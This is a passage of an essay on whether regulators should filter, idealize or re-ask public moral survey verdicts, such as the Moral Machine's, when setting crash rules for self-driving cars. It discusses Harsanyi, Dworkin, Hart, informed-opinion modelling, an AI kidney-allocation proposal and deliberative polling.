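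The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, responded by excluding what he called antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi wrote that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". His wish to see his neighbour suffer is ignored, but his other wishes, such as the wish to eat, still count in full.

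Excluding such wishes entirely matters because discounting them may not be enough. If a regulator gave each hostile vote a tenth of the normal weight, a hostile majority of more than ten to one would still win. Chang makes this point about a hypothetical case in which Nazis who want to be rid of Jews outnumber them so heavily that a utilitarian sum favors the Nazis. Whatever the discount, a large enough ratio of Nazis to Jews would overcome it.

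Harsanyi's filter misses selective sympathy, a more ordinary kind of bias that need not involve malice. He kept altruistic preferences, including the extra weight people give to family and friends. The legal scholar Paul Brest thought that decisions based on racially selective sympathy were unfair in the same way as decisions based on open hostility. The Moral Machine's users were mostly college-educated, and many who spared the executive may have done so because they found it easier to identify with him. Harsanyi later accepted a broader exclusion that also covers altruistic preferences.

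Other source tests, like Rawls's for competent judges, assess the person. Excluding the "manifestly unethical" is a riskier test of this kind. If a developer identifies unethical people by their choices, the test screens for content rather than source, and it will seem to confirm whatever views the developer started with.

### Testing the content

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin proposed a different test, which separates personal preferences, about the goods and opportunities a person will enjoy himself, from external preferences, about what other people get. For example, a white applicant may favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that only personal preferences should count when a government works out what would satisfy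 people most. He would also exclude kindly external preferences, and personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as a wish for white company that comes from prejudice.

Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. Suppose some people want a swimming pool and their neighbours, who don't swim, support them. The swimmers' wish then gets more weight than their own preferences would give it. H. L. A. Hart, who had also opposed Devlin, rejected this argument in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). Each swimmer and each neighbour counts once in the example, so nobody's preference counts twice. Ignoring the neighbours would be "undercounting", and presumably just as unfair.

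Hart also pointed out that external preferences can help a vulnerable group. When England decriminalised homosexual acts in 1967, the external preferences of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive. He concluded that when an external preference is objectionable, it is because of what it would do to people, such as denying them liberty or respect, not because it is about others. His criticism also applies to the survey. About a third of responses to the status dilemmas spared the homeless person, and hardly any of these can have come from homeless people. Dworkin's filter would discard them along with the responses that did not spare the homeless person.

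Dworkin's argument in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) no longer depends on double counting. He imagines a woman, Sarah, whom many people love so much that they want her preferences to count twice. If the government satisfies their wish as it would any other, Sarah ends up with much more than she otherwise would, even though the official rule treats everyone alike. Dworkin then replaces Sarah's admirers with a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. A utilitarian has to say that the Nazi's theory is false, since utilitarianism weighs everyone's preferences on the same scale. Dworkin thinks the utilitarian contradicts himself if he also works to satisfy the Nazi's wish as if it had as good a claim as any other.

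This is a better argument, but "contradiction" overstates it. As Chang replies, a utilitarian can believe that the Nazi is wrong and still think himself obliged to count the Nazi's disappointment. He would then be acting partly on views he considers baseless because enough people hold them, which is awkward but not illogical. The argument also applies to any rival political theory, so it excludes the preferences of people who want society to follow Rawls's theory of justice as well as those of Nazis. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker proposed a narrower filter, which would remove external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth.

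Dworkin's test, applied strictly to crashes, removes almost everything the Moral Machine collected. Its users judged what should happen to strangers, so nearly all their verdicts are external, including the preference for saving more lives. Suppose a car must kill either an executive or a homeless man, and 100 bystanders divide as the survey's users did, with about 68 for the executive and 32 for the homeless man. If the two men at risk also vote for themselves, the executive wins by 69 to 33. If the bystanders' votes are excluded, the two men tie. If the car must kill either five people or one, the people at risk vote five to one. The test leads to a tie between individuals and a preference for saving more lives, but it does so by replacing the survey with the wishes of the potential victims.

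This puts the test at odds with Rawls, who admitted judgments only from people with nothing to gain. Dworkin would discard the disinterested bystander and keep the pedestrian who wants to live. They differ because Dworkin wanted to know whose wishes a government should satisfy, while Rawls wanted evidence about which principles are right. A person's own stake is relevant to the first question but can distort an answer to the second. A survey verdict can be used for either purpose, so anyone screening it has to choose the purpose first.

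### Blocking the result

All these tests are what the political theorist Robert Goodin calls input filters, because they exclude certain preferences before the rest are counted. An output filter lets every preference count but blocks certain results. Constitutional rights work this way, as does Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Dworkin used rights as a practical substitute for his external-preference test. Since no one can tell from a vote how much it reflects external preferences, he would protect the liberties that such preferences are most likely to threaten, such as free speech and sexual freedom.

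In *Laundering preferences* (first published in 1986), Goodin (1995) thinks that critics of utilitarianism turn to rights too early. If some preferences are "dirty", he thinks we should first see whether we can launder them. In his view, this seems difficult mainly because economists treat a preference as just a position in a ranking, which leaves out why people want what they want. He also argues that deciding to combine people's preferences itself limits which preferences can count.

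A regulator can apply an output filter without knowing anyone's motives. But the filter treats a verdict the same way whether the reasons behind it are good or bad, and it can miss prejudice that works indirectly. For example, a ban on using social status would not stop a car from favouring its own passengers, who may be richer on average than pedestrians.

| What the filter tests | Proposal | What a regulator must know | What a click supplies |
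|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Dworkin's 1966 tests | Why the person chose, and whether he applies that reason elsewhere | No reason, and only weak evidence of consistency across choices |
| Source | Harsanyi's exclusion of malice | The person's motive | Nothing |
| Content | Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences | Whether the person has a stake in the outcome | The choice, but not the stake |
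| Content | Baker's narrower exclusion | Whether the preference denies equal worth | The choice, but not the view behind it |
| Result | Goodin's output filters | Which results are unacceptable | Not needed |

A survey could collect some of the missing information by asking people to explain their choices. But once respondents know which explanations will disqualify them, they can offer a respectable one for a choice they made out of prejudice.

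If a regulator has only clicks, without the reasons or motives behind them, deleting just the objectionable ones would badly distort the result. Suppose she removes every verdict that spared an executive over a homeless person. The remaining third all spare the homeless person, so a car that followed them would hit the executive every time. To screen fairly, she has to discard the whole comparison. The data then contain no preference about status, and she still needs a rule for choosing between the two men.

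### Status, sex and age

Whether the preferences for executives, women and the young are screened out depends heavily on the choice of filter. The table gives the likely result for each filter if a regulator had the information it requires.

| Filter | Executives over homeless people | Women over men | The young over the elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's reasons | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Often kept |
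| Harsanyi's malice | Removed only if contempt or envy lies behind it | Kept | Kept |
| Dworkin's external preferences | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Baker's equal worth | Removed | Probably removed | Disputed |
| A ban on personal features | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Every filter except Harsanyi's removes or blocks most of the basis for the preference for sparing higher-status people, though some of it might still pass Dworkin's tests of reasons. Someone may sincerely think that cars should spare the person whose death would harm the most other people, and believe that this is usually the executive. He must then apply the same rule when choosing between a nurse and a banker, or between a homeless mother and an executive without children. If he abandons the rule in those cases, he was probably never relying on it.

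The preference for women is weaker in the survey, at about 56% to 44%, and harder to defend with a reason of this kind. Many people know "women and children first" only as a slogan they have heard repeated. Greater frailty cannot justify the preference either, because everyone the car does not spare in these dilemmas is certain to die. Harsanyi's filter lets the preference through because protectiveness towards women is not malice. That seems a fault in the filter, since a man whom the car kills for being a man loses as much as he would if the motive were malice.

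Age differs from gender and social status because there is a serious reason to favour the young that does not treat old people as inferior. An old person has already had most of a normal life, while a child has not. Harris, a strong critic of the Moral Machine, discussed this "fair innings" argument in *The Value of Life* (1985). Someone who accepts it can still hold that everyone is equally entitled to a full life. Since almost everyone is young before being old, the same rule gives each person priority at one time and denies it at another. Women and men do not trade places in this way, and neither do most executives and most homeless people.

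A ban on personal features rules out the fair innings argument. The argument can pass Dworkin's tests, because they exclude judgments of moral inferiority based on traits that people can't help, and it doesn't rely on such a judgment. But it would not justify everyone who spared the young, because a user who thought old people were useless gave the same answer as one who thought children deserve a chance to grow up.

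Even a respectable reason may imply verdicts that the people who give it would reject. Many people would say that a child should live because she has more years ahead of her. This differs slightly from the fair innings argument, on which she should live because she has had fewer years. Women live longer than men on average, and homeless people tend to die young, so if years ahead are what matter, a car should often spare a woman over a man of the same age, and an executive over a homeless man of the same age. The fair innings argument does not have these consequences, because two people of the same age have had the same number of years. A consistency test would therefore treat the two reasons differently, and a regulator would have to know which one each person had to decide which verdicts about age to keep.

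Dworkin's external-preference test removes the bystanders' verdicts about age but doesn't settle how to compare the people at risk. An old man may want to live as much as a child does, and the baby in the stroller has no view on the matter. Age may make no difference if the regulator weighs how strongly each person wants to live, but the child will probably take priority if she weighs how much each stands to lose.

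Screening out the age preference could also overrule some of the older people it protects, since the Moral Machine's older respondents favoured the young too. Chang discusses a puzzle of Sen's about this kind of conflict. A prudish man does not want to read a racy novel and a lewd man does. But both would rather the prude read it, because the prude wants to keep it from the lewd man and the lewd man would enjoy shocking the prude. If only their preferences about their own reading count, the lewd man gets the book, and both are less satisfied than if the prude had read it. Allan Gibbard's solution, which Chang accepts, is to let people waive their rights by agreement. An elderly passenger might tell her own car to put a child's life before hers. But she can't waive the protection of an old man on the pavement, and strangers in a crash have no time to agree.

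### Does screening assume the answer?

A regulator who calls the preference for executives a prejudice must already believe that status has no bearing on who should live, but this is the kind of principle she hoped to get from the survey. If she already knows the principle, she doesn't need the survey for it, and if she doesn't, she has no grounds for discarding those verdicts. Chang similarly argues that double counting looks like a fault only to someone who has already decided that external preferences should not count.

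One reply is that several of the filters are formal, meaning they test how a person holds a view rather than what the view is. Someone with no opinion about executives can still notice that a respondent has relied on an absurd factual claim, repeated what others think, or abandoned his own reason in the next case. People apply similar tests in any serious argument, and these filters would probably remove much careless judgment.

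But formal tests would remove careless judgments on both sides. Someone who says that all lives are equal only because everybody says so is also parroting, so his verdict would be removed. Nobody can tell in advance whether the remaining verdicts would favour executives more or less. Formal tests also let through a prejudice that its holder has thought out and applies consistently. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare described a Nazi fanatic who sincerely accepts that he should die too if he turns out to be Jewish. Excluding him requires a moral principle, Dworkin's rule against treating people as inferior for traits they can't help.

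Another reply is that the regulator relied on a principle of equality when she decided to count everyone's verdict once. Dworkin's argument about Sarah and the Nazi supports this reply, even if it does not establish a strict contradiction. If she had to justify the rule to the homeless man it would sacrifice, she might tell him that his opinion had as much weight as anyone else's because he is their equal. It would be strange to add that he must die because most of them think his life is worth less than an executive's. She can therefore exclude that view by appealing to the principle that the count already needed.

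Hart would distinguish an equal vote from an equal outcome. The losing side in a fair vote need not infer that others despise it, because the result may show only that it has too few supporters. This is a good answer when people disagree about a swimming pool, and perhaps when they disagree about age. It is less convincing when the winning view is that the losers matter less. Hart himself thought some liberties were too precious to depend on even a fair vote, and surely the same is true of a person's claim not to die because they are poor.

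The regulator can reasonably appeal to equality to screen out the preference for executives, and probably the one for women. But she could get much the same result by letting people say that a car should ignore status and gender. A filter would make more difference on age, because many people favour the young even when they have the option of ignoring age. Both sides can appeal to equality here, since ignoring age gives everyone the same protection in every crash, while favouring the young gives everyone the same chance of a full life. A regulator who removes the age preference as a prejudice has chosen the first idea of equality over the second, and she needs to defend that choice with an argument about age. CREP also begins by screening public verdicts, so anyone using it faces the same choice.

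## Estimating what people would say if better informed

A regulator can try to correct verdicts that rest on factual mistakes instead of discarding them, which is the aim of idealization. For example, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in the US Supreme Court case *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that Americans knew little about how the death penalty worked and would find it unjust if they were better informed. But he conceded that a desire for retribution might persist even if people were better informed. Someone who supports execution because they believe murderers deserve to die may not be mistaken about any facts.

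### Ideal observers and informed selves

Roderick Firth gave the idea its classic form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his account, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. An ideal observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact. He is also consistent, has no stake in the outcome and feels no attachment to particular people, but is otherwise normal. Firth left moral knowledge out of the description because it would be circular to define wrongness by the reactions of someone who already knows right from wrong.

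Richard Brandt started from actual people instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, without pressure from praise, reward or authority. A fear of dogs that began with a childhood bite might fade under this treatment, and so might someone's dislike of a group if he picked it up from his parents.

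Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) treats a person's fully informed self as an adviser to their actual self. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account that is what is good for him. Railton's account of morality adds the condition that everyone's interests count equally.

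A regulator needs that condition too, because survey respondents are judging cases about strangers. A respondent could know everything about an executive and a homeless man and still not care about the homeless man. Brandt's and Railton's accounts also give the regulator a separate informed self for each respondent, and if those selves disagree, she still has to decide how to count their views.

### Simulating an informed public

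Political scientists had a different reason for asking what an informed public would choose. Many voters know little about policy, and some scholars thought this did little harm, because shortcuts such as following one's party would lead people to the choices they would have made if informed. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij points out in *Political Knowledge* that one can test this claim by comparing people's actual choices with an estimate of their informed ones. Larry Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996) did this for six US presidential elections. Althaus's *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) applied a similar method to policy questions from American surveys in 1988 and 1992.

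The method needs a survey that records each person's opinion, demographic profile and political knowledge. Althaus measured knowledge with factual questions, such as who holds a particular office, while Bartels relied on interviewers' ratings. The researcher then fits a model of this form:

P(support) = Λ(a + b·d + c·k + e·d·k)

Here d is the person's profile, such as age, income and religion, and k is the knowledge score, from 0 to 1. The function Λ turns any number into a probability, and the fitting procedure chooses a, b, c and e to match the answers. The last term is an interaction, which lets knowledge move different groups in different directions. The researcher next sets k to 1 for all N respondents, leaves their profiles alone, and averages again:

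Informed support = (1/N) × Σ Λ(a + b·dᵢ + c + e·dᵢ)

The difference between this figure and actual support is the information effect. Suppose 1,000 people say whether a self-driving car should always brake in its lane and never swerve, with these invented results:

| Group | Knowledge | People | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drivers | High | 100 | 70% |
| Non-drivers | Low | 500 | 50% |
| Drivers | High | 300 | 30% |
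| Drivers | Low | 100 | 50% |

Actual support is 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. The model predicts that if everyone had high knowledge, support would be 70% among the 600 non-drivers and 30% among the 400 drivers, for a total of 540 people, or a 54% majority. Dropping the uninformed people instead would have given 40%, because most of the informed people are drivers. The estimate changes by 20 percentage points for each of the 600 uninformed people, an average of 12 points across the whole sample. Overall support rises by only 8 points because some of these changes are toward support and others are away from it.

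Real surveys show a similar pattern. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) cites Althaus's 2003 book, where simulating a better-informed public shifted opinion by an average of 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 for the public as a whole. The simulated public was less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights issues but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. Bartels found that individuals' votes deviated from fully informed votes by about 10 points on average, and that incumbent presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. His Wilson Quarterly article, *The Irrational Electorate*, puts voters' actual choices about halfway between informed choices and coin flips.

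Ahlstrom-Vij would let such estimates decide elections. In his system, which he calls modelled democracy, everyone votes, and a statistical model then estimates what the electorate would have chosen with full information. He illustrates this with a British survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions and asked how people had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. When he simulates full information, support for remaining rises from 49.4% to 54.5%, which would have reversed the result among these respondents.

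He thinks this is fairer than John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. The philosopher David Estlund had objected that educated people may share biases that come from being wealthy or white, so others can reasonably refuse to be ruled by them. In the simulation, a poor voter stays poor and counts as much as anyone else. But the model replaces her vote with a probability derived from other people's answers, and she might reasonably object to that too.

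### Correcting judgments about kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a similar correction for moral judgments. They describe a surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. to choose who would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was still groggy, had only a few minutes to decide and no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict what he would say if he were informed, rational and impartial, citing Firth's ideal observer as their inspiration.

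The researchers begin by asking people which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. They then tidy the list, add features that ethicists consider relevant, and check the result with new participants. In their early surveys, the vast majority wanted to ignore race, gender, religion and wealth. Almost everyone wanted to consider urgency, time on the waiting list, chance of success, age and life expectancy. People disagreed more about criminal records and the number of dependants.

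Participants next choose between patients whose features conflict, such as one who has more dependants and another who would live longer. Unlike the Moral Machine's users, they can also flip a coin. A machine-learning program uses the listed features to build a model of each person's choices, and the researchers test the model on choices not used to build it.

So far, the model only predicts what people actually say. The researchers would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information about the patients and measuring how much their choices change. They would detect confusion by having the patients differ on three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the complexity may have overwhelmed her, but the extra features may also make a real difference to the case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two explanations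 are hard to tell apart.

To correct for bias, they would leave out of the model the features that people think should be ignored. A postcode can still reveal a patient's likely race or wealth, so they would also check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of getting a kidney, and adjust the model if the chances differ.

The surgeon would still make the decision. If the prediction matched his choice, he could be more confident, and if it didn't, he would have a reason to stop and consult someone. The proposal is mostly a research plan, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that they have not tested all the corrections. But some of the planned experiments would collect data that the Moral Machine left out. For example, they suggest varying life expectancy separately from age to find out which people care about. This would help separate the fair innings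 argument for sparing a child from the argument that she has more years ahead.

The best argument for estimating what people would say if better informed is that it holds them to standards they already accept. Almost everyone agrees that ignorance, confusion and bias distort moral judgments, and people criticise their opponents for all three. For example, a surgeon who chose the wrong patient because he misread a chart would want someone to tell him.

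The argument works better for ignorance than for bias. Suppose a participant sincerely believes that wealthy patients should come first. The researchers would remove wealth from his model because most other participants reject it, so they would be correcting him by the other participants' standard, not his own. People disagree about whether the number of dependants should matter, so there is no shared standard to apply there. Researchers who define bias as whatever most people reject are still counting verdicts, though about general features rather than particular patients.

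### What justifies the correction

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone should care what people would say under ideal conditions. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, the answer is easy, because a clear-headed and informed person is more likely to get them right. But a philosopher who defines wrongness as whatever an ideal observer would disapprove of cannot give this answer, because that definition leaves no independent fact for the observer to get right. Requiring full information may then look like an arbitrary addition that spares the theory from embarrassing results.

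Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat an ideal observer's disapproval only as evidence that an act is wrong, so they can justify correcting people's judgments as a way to discover independent moral facts. Yet they also hope to build human morality into a machine without assuming that moral judgments are objectively correct. If there are no such facts, their remaining justification is that people accept the standards behind the corrections.

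That justification doesn't apply when a participant learns a fact about a patient and says it makes no moral difference. The researchers then have no grounds for changing her verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg seem to accept this, because they call a more informed judgment better only when the new information is relevant and the participant sees that it is. Althaus's method has no such condition. It changes a person's estimated opinion because better-informed people like her think differently, whether or not she would accept their reasons.

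### Whether the informed self speaks for the person

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that a fully informed self has any authority over the actual one. To know everything relevant about possible lives, a person would have to know what it is like to live each of them. But living a life changes a person's character and concerns, and one person may not be able to hold all the resulting outlooks together. Even if a fully informed self could combine them, it might be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why that person should care what it wants.

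Rosati was writing about a person's own good, and the objection is weaker when the question is what should happen to strangers. A respondent who knew what it was like to sleep on the street might well be a better judge of whether a car should sacrifice a homeless man. But the more this informed respondent differs from the person who took the survey, the harder it is to attribute her verdict to that person. Although her better judgment might be a reason to trust the verdict, relying on it would not give the person surveyed a say in the rules, which was one of the main reasons for asking the public.

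J. David Velleman raises a different problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). One can present the same fact in technical language, as a story or in a photograph, and each version may produce a different desire. So there may be no single answer to what someone would want after confronting the facts. Bigman and Gray's results on age show that the wording of survey questions can have a similar effect. Anyone estimating what people would want if fully informed therefore has to say which presentation is the right one, and the facts alone don't settle that.

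Making the facts as vivid as possible can change a person's preference without showing that it was irrational. Allan Gibbard suggested in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside other people's bodies might no longer want to eat in company. It would be odd to conclude that his earlier wish to have dinner with friends had been irrational.

These objections are serious when a theory requires people to know everything, but much less so when it makes only small corrections to their beliefs. A man who learns that most homeless people are not criminals remains the same person, and it hardly matters whether he learns it from a chart or a conversation.

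### What could check the estimate

Even a modest estimate of informed opinion may be wrong. In the braking example, the calculation assumes that uninformed non-drivers would agree with the informed ones if they learned the same facts. But people who choose to learn about crashes may have been more cautious to begin with, and the model doesn't account for that difference unless the survey recorded it. If so, teaching the others the same facts would not raise their support to 70%.

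Adding more personal traits to the model helps only up to a point, because if it holds all of someone's attitudes fixed, knowledge cannot change any of them. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore includes party, religion and union membership in the profile but leaves out authoritarian dispositions, because learning more might affect how those dispositions develop. This choice is reasonable, but it partly determines the estimate of what an informed public would think.

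*Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package* describes work by Ahlstrom-Vij in which information effects on American views about immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws declined between 2004 and 2016. He takes the decline as evidence that the country had entered a "post-truth" period. If he is right, a small effect might mean that well-informed people had stopped letting the facts influence them, rather than that the public had little to learn.

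A regulator could not do this calculation for the Moral Machine, because the site did not test what users knew. It is also hard to say what such a test should contain. Questions about office-holders indicate fairly well whether someone follows politics, but they have little to do with whether a car should spare a child over an old man. Crash statistics would be more relevant, but two people could know all of them and still disagree about whether a car should favor the young.

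Researchers can check parts of the process by testing a model's predictions against people's actual choices and by running experiments to see how one fact changes the average answer. But nobody has ever been fully informed, so researchers have no observation to compare with the final estimate. A deliberative poll gives people information instead of calculating its effect. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a few days of briefing cannot produce the habits of thought of someone who has followed politics for years, so a poll that contradicted the model would not refute it.

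A researcher also can't check the estimate just by asking people whether they accept it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues from the Duke University team behind the kidney project report giving participants fake, randomly assigned feedback, supposedly from an AI, on what they cared about morally. Participants then favoured patients with higher life expectancy if the "AI" had said they would care more about life expectancy. A surgeon who comes to agree with a prediction of his own better judgment may therefore just be deferring to it, particularly since his answers to the same kidney question may vary from day to day.

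Predicting what people currently think is easier than estimating what they would think if better informed, and researchers can check the predictions. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, from September 2026, compared the answers of AI respondents with those of American adults on nearly 300 questions. The AI respondents, which Pew created with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, missed the human figures by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no AI respondent chose. For example, none said that abortion should be illegal in all cases, so a regulator who relied on them would miss a view that 11% of adults held.

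The average error is almost twice the average collective shift that Althaus found. This suggests that a regulator who asked a language model what an informed public would think could easily mistake the model's errors for the effect of information. Althaus's own calculation isn't undermined, because it starts from real people's answers. The AI respondents were better informed than the public in one way, since 98% of them identified a right that the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52% of adults. But only 3% answered that they had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% of adults, so they aren't a sample of Americans who had learned more.

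Pew ran the model on a low reasoning setting, and newer models may be more accurate. A system trained on people's own choices, as in the kidney proposal, may also do better. In *Generative AI voting*, language models predicted group decisions more accurately than individual ones, but a predictive machine-learning model outperformed all of them.

### Using predictions without obeying them

Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, defend a more limited use of AI predictions. They distinguish using a prediction as information from making it part of the procedure that settles a policy. They also distinguish predictions about individuals from predictions about groups, and predictions of what people prefer from inferences about the values behind those preferences. They suggest policymakers could use AI to look for likely objections to a proposal, check their own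 beliefs about what the public would accept, and help justify a policy.

An error of 12 points matters much less for these purposes. If a model wrongly predicts that older people will object to a rule about crashes, the regulator wastes some time consulting them, whereas they would lose their say if the prediction counted as their vote. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) similarly treats such systems as tools for discovery and seeking agreement, and warns against making their results binding. It also stresses that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they make a decision, so it is risky to apply an estimate from one setting to another.

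Inferring values could also help by showing what information people need. Suppose a model indicates that many people favour executives only because they believe that an executive's death costs other people their jobs. The regulator can tell these people how companies replace executives and ask them again, instead of calculating what they would say if they knew.

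## Asking again after people have deliberated

Althaus tried to estimate informed opinion from survey data. Researchers can instead tell people a relevant fact, ask them again and record what they say. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has built a method around this idea, which he calls deliberative polling. An ordinary poll records what people say when most of them know little about the question and have hardly discussed it. To find out what they would say under better conditions, Fishkin brings a few hundred people together, gives them time, balanced information and the company of people who disagree with them, and then records their answers.

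He thinks people are ignorant because they have little incentive to learn, not because they are incapable. One opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything, so it makes sense for a busy person not to study trade policy. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. In a room of a few hundred people whose answers will be published, each opinion counts for more, so the effort of learning about an issue is easier to justify.

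In a deliberative poll, researchers can give uninformed people the facts and see whether they come to agree with informed people like them. The model in the braking example assumed that they would. The poll also lets respondents decide for themselves whether to change their verdicts, instead of having a researcher change them.

### How a deliberative poll works

The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought registered voters from around the country to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes its design, in which each step is meant to rule out a fault in ordinary opinion or a rival explanation of the results.

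1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public. In this case, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 voters from a panel built to represent the country. Random selection keeps out the enthusiasts who dominate open consultations and who sought out the Moral Machine.
2. Participants fill in a questionnaire before they see any material. Otherwise nobody could tell whether deliberation had changed their views or they had arrived with them.
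3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee of people with differing views has checked for accuracy and balance. This is meant to rule out answers based on ignorance or on one side's facts.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. The Dallas groups averaged about 13 people. Most everyday political talk is between people who already agree, and random assignment prevents that. A moderator brings out the arguments on each side without revealing a view, partly to stop the group from drifting further in the direction it already leaned.
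5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, so nobody has to rely on a single authority.
6. Participants answer the same questionnaire again in confidence. They never vote by show of hands or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.
7. A control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussion. If news events or the repetition of the questions had changed people's minds, the control group's answers should have changed too. In 2019 it had 844 members.

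Even with a control group, people who will give up a weekend to discuss politics with strangers may be more open to persuasion than people who will only fill in a questionnaire. The researchers looked for such differences and found few. The two groups did about equally well on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and they were equally likely to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. The groups could still differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. The design also tests all the steps together, so it can't show which of them changed people's minds.

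Fishkin calls the final answers "considered judgments", using the term more loosely than Rawls did. The participants have learned relevant facts, heard several sides, and face no penalty for their answers, so they come much closer to meeting Rawls's conditions than Moral Machine users do. But Rawls also excluded anyone who stood to gain from the verdict, and the Dallas participants were voting on their own taxes and health insurance.

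### What changed in Dallas

All but three of the 526 participants finished the weekend. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised, meaning that most Republicans and most Democrats took opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the extreme rating (0 or 10) on its side.

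The press mostly reported the result on immigration. Before the weekend, 79% of Republicans wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States legally, and afterwards 40% did. The average Republican rating fell from 7.9 to 5.3, which is still slightly above the midpoint. So the change was large, but many Republicans seem to have moved from firm support to uncertainty or mild support. Some of the other changes were equally large:

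| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
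| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 polarised proposals. On 20, they converged significantly more than in the control group, which barely changed. Among people who had begun at 0 or 10, the two sides moved closer on all 26. Some of that would happen by chance, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But on every proposal, the two sides converged significantly more than the control group's most extreme members, who were under the same constraint.

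These results make it hard to dismiss survey answers as fixed expressions of party loyalty, but they don't establish that the later answers are better. Participants also came to like the other party more. Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Fishkin and colleagues welcome this, and in politics they are probably right to. But a person may give up a harsh view because the arguments against it are good, or because a friendly woman in his group has an undocumented cousin, and his answers to the second questionnaire would change in the same way. Meeting her may also be a good way to learn what a policy does to people, in which case the friendliness is part of the evidence.

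### Ten months later

The researchers questioned both groups again in July 2020. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into one score, from most liberal to most conservative. By July, the participants' scores had moved a long way back towards where they started, and the weekend's effect on policy views, measured against the control group, seemed to have disappeared.

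In October 2020, however, Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in voting intentions was 28.2 percentage points among the participants and 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think this was because the weekend made people more engaged citizens. Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing, and by July knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. The explanation is plausible but depends on assumptions that the experiment did not test, including that nothing unmeasured affected both engagement and voting. In any case, a vote for a candidate is weak evidence of whether a person's verdict on refugees had lasted.

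Fishkin and colleagues say that the return to earlier views does not undermine the consultation, because they want to know what people think while the issues are fresh and the competing arguments are in mind. Afterwards people forget, and they go back to their usual friends and news sources. On this view, the answers participants gave on the last day in Dallas still count as a recommendation, even though their views later changed.

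Rawls, however, wanted considered judgments to be stable. A view that fades within a year may not meet that standard, depending on why it faded. A student who has forgotten a proof hasn't changed her mind about the theorem, and she would accept it again if someone took her through the steps. Some participants may have forgotten the case for admitting refugees in the same way. Others may have heard better replies from friends and rejected it. The July survey can't distinguish these explanations, but a second meeting could. If participants returned to their September answers when reminded of the arguments, the regulator would have good reason to rely on those answers. If they didn't, she would have to ask what about the weekend had produced the September answers.

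### Public forums on AI

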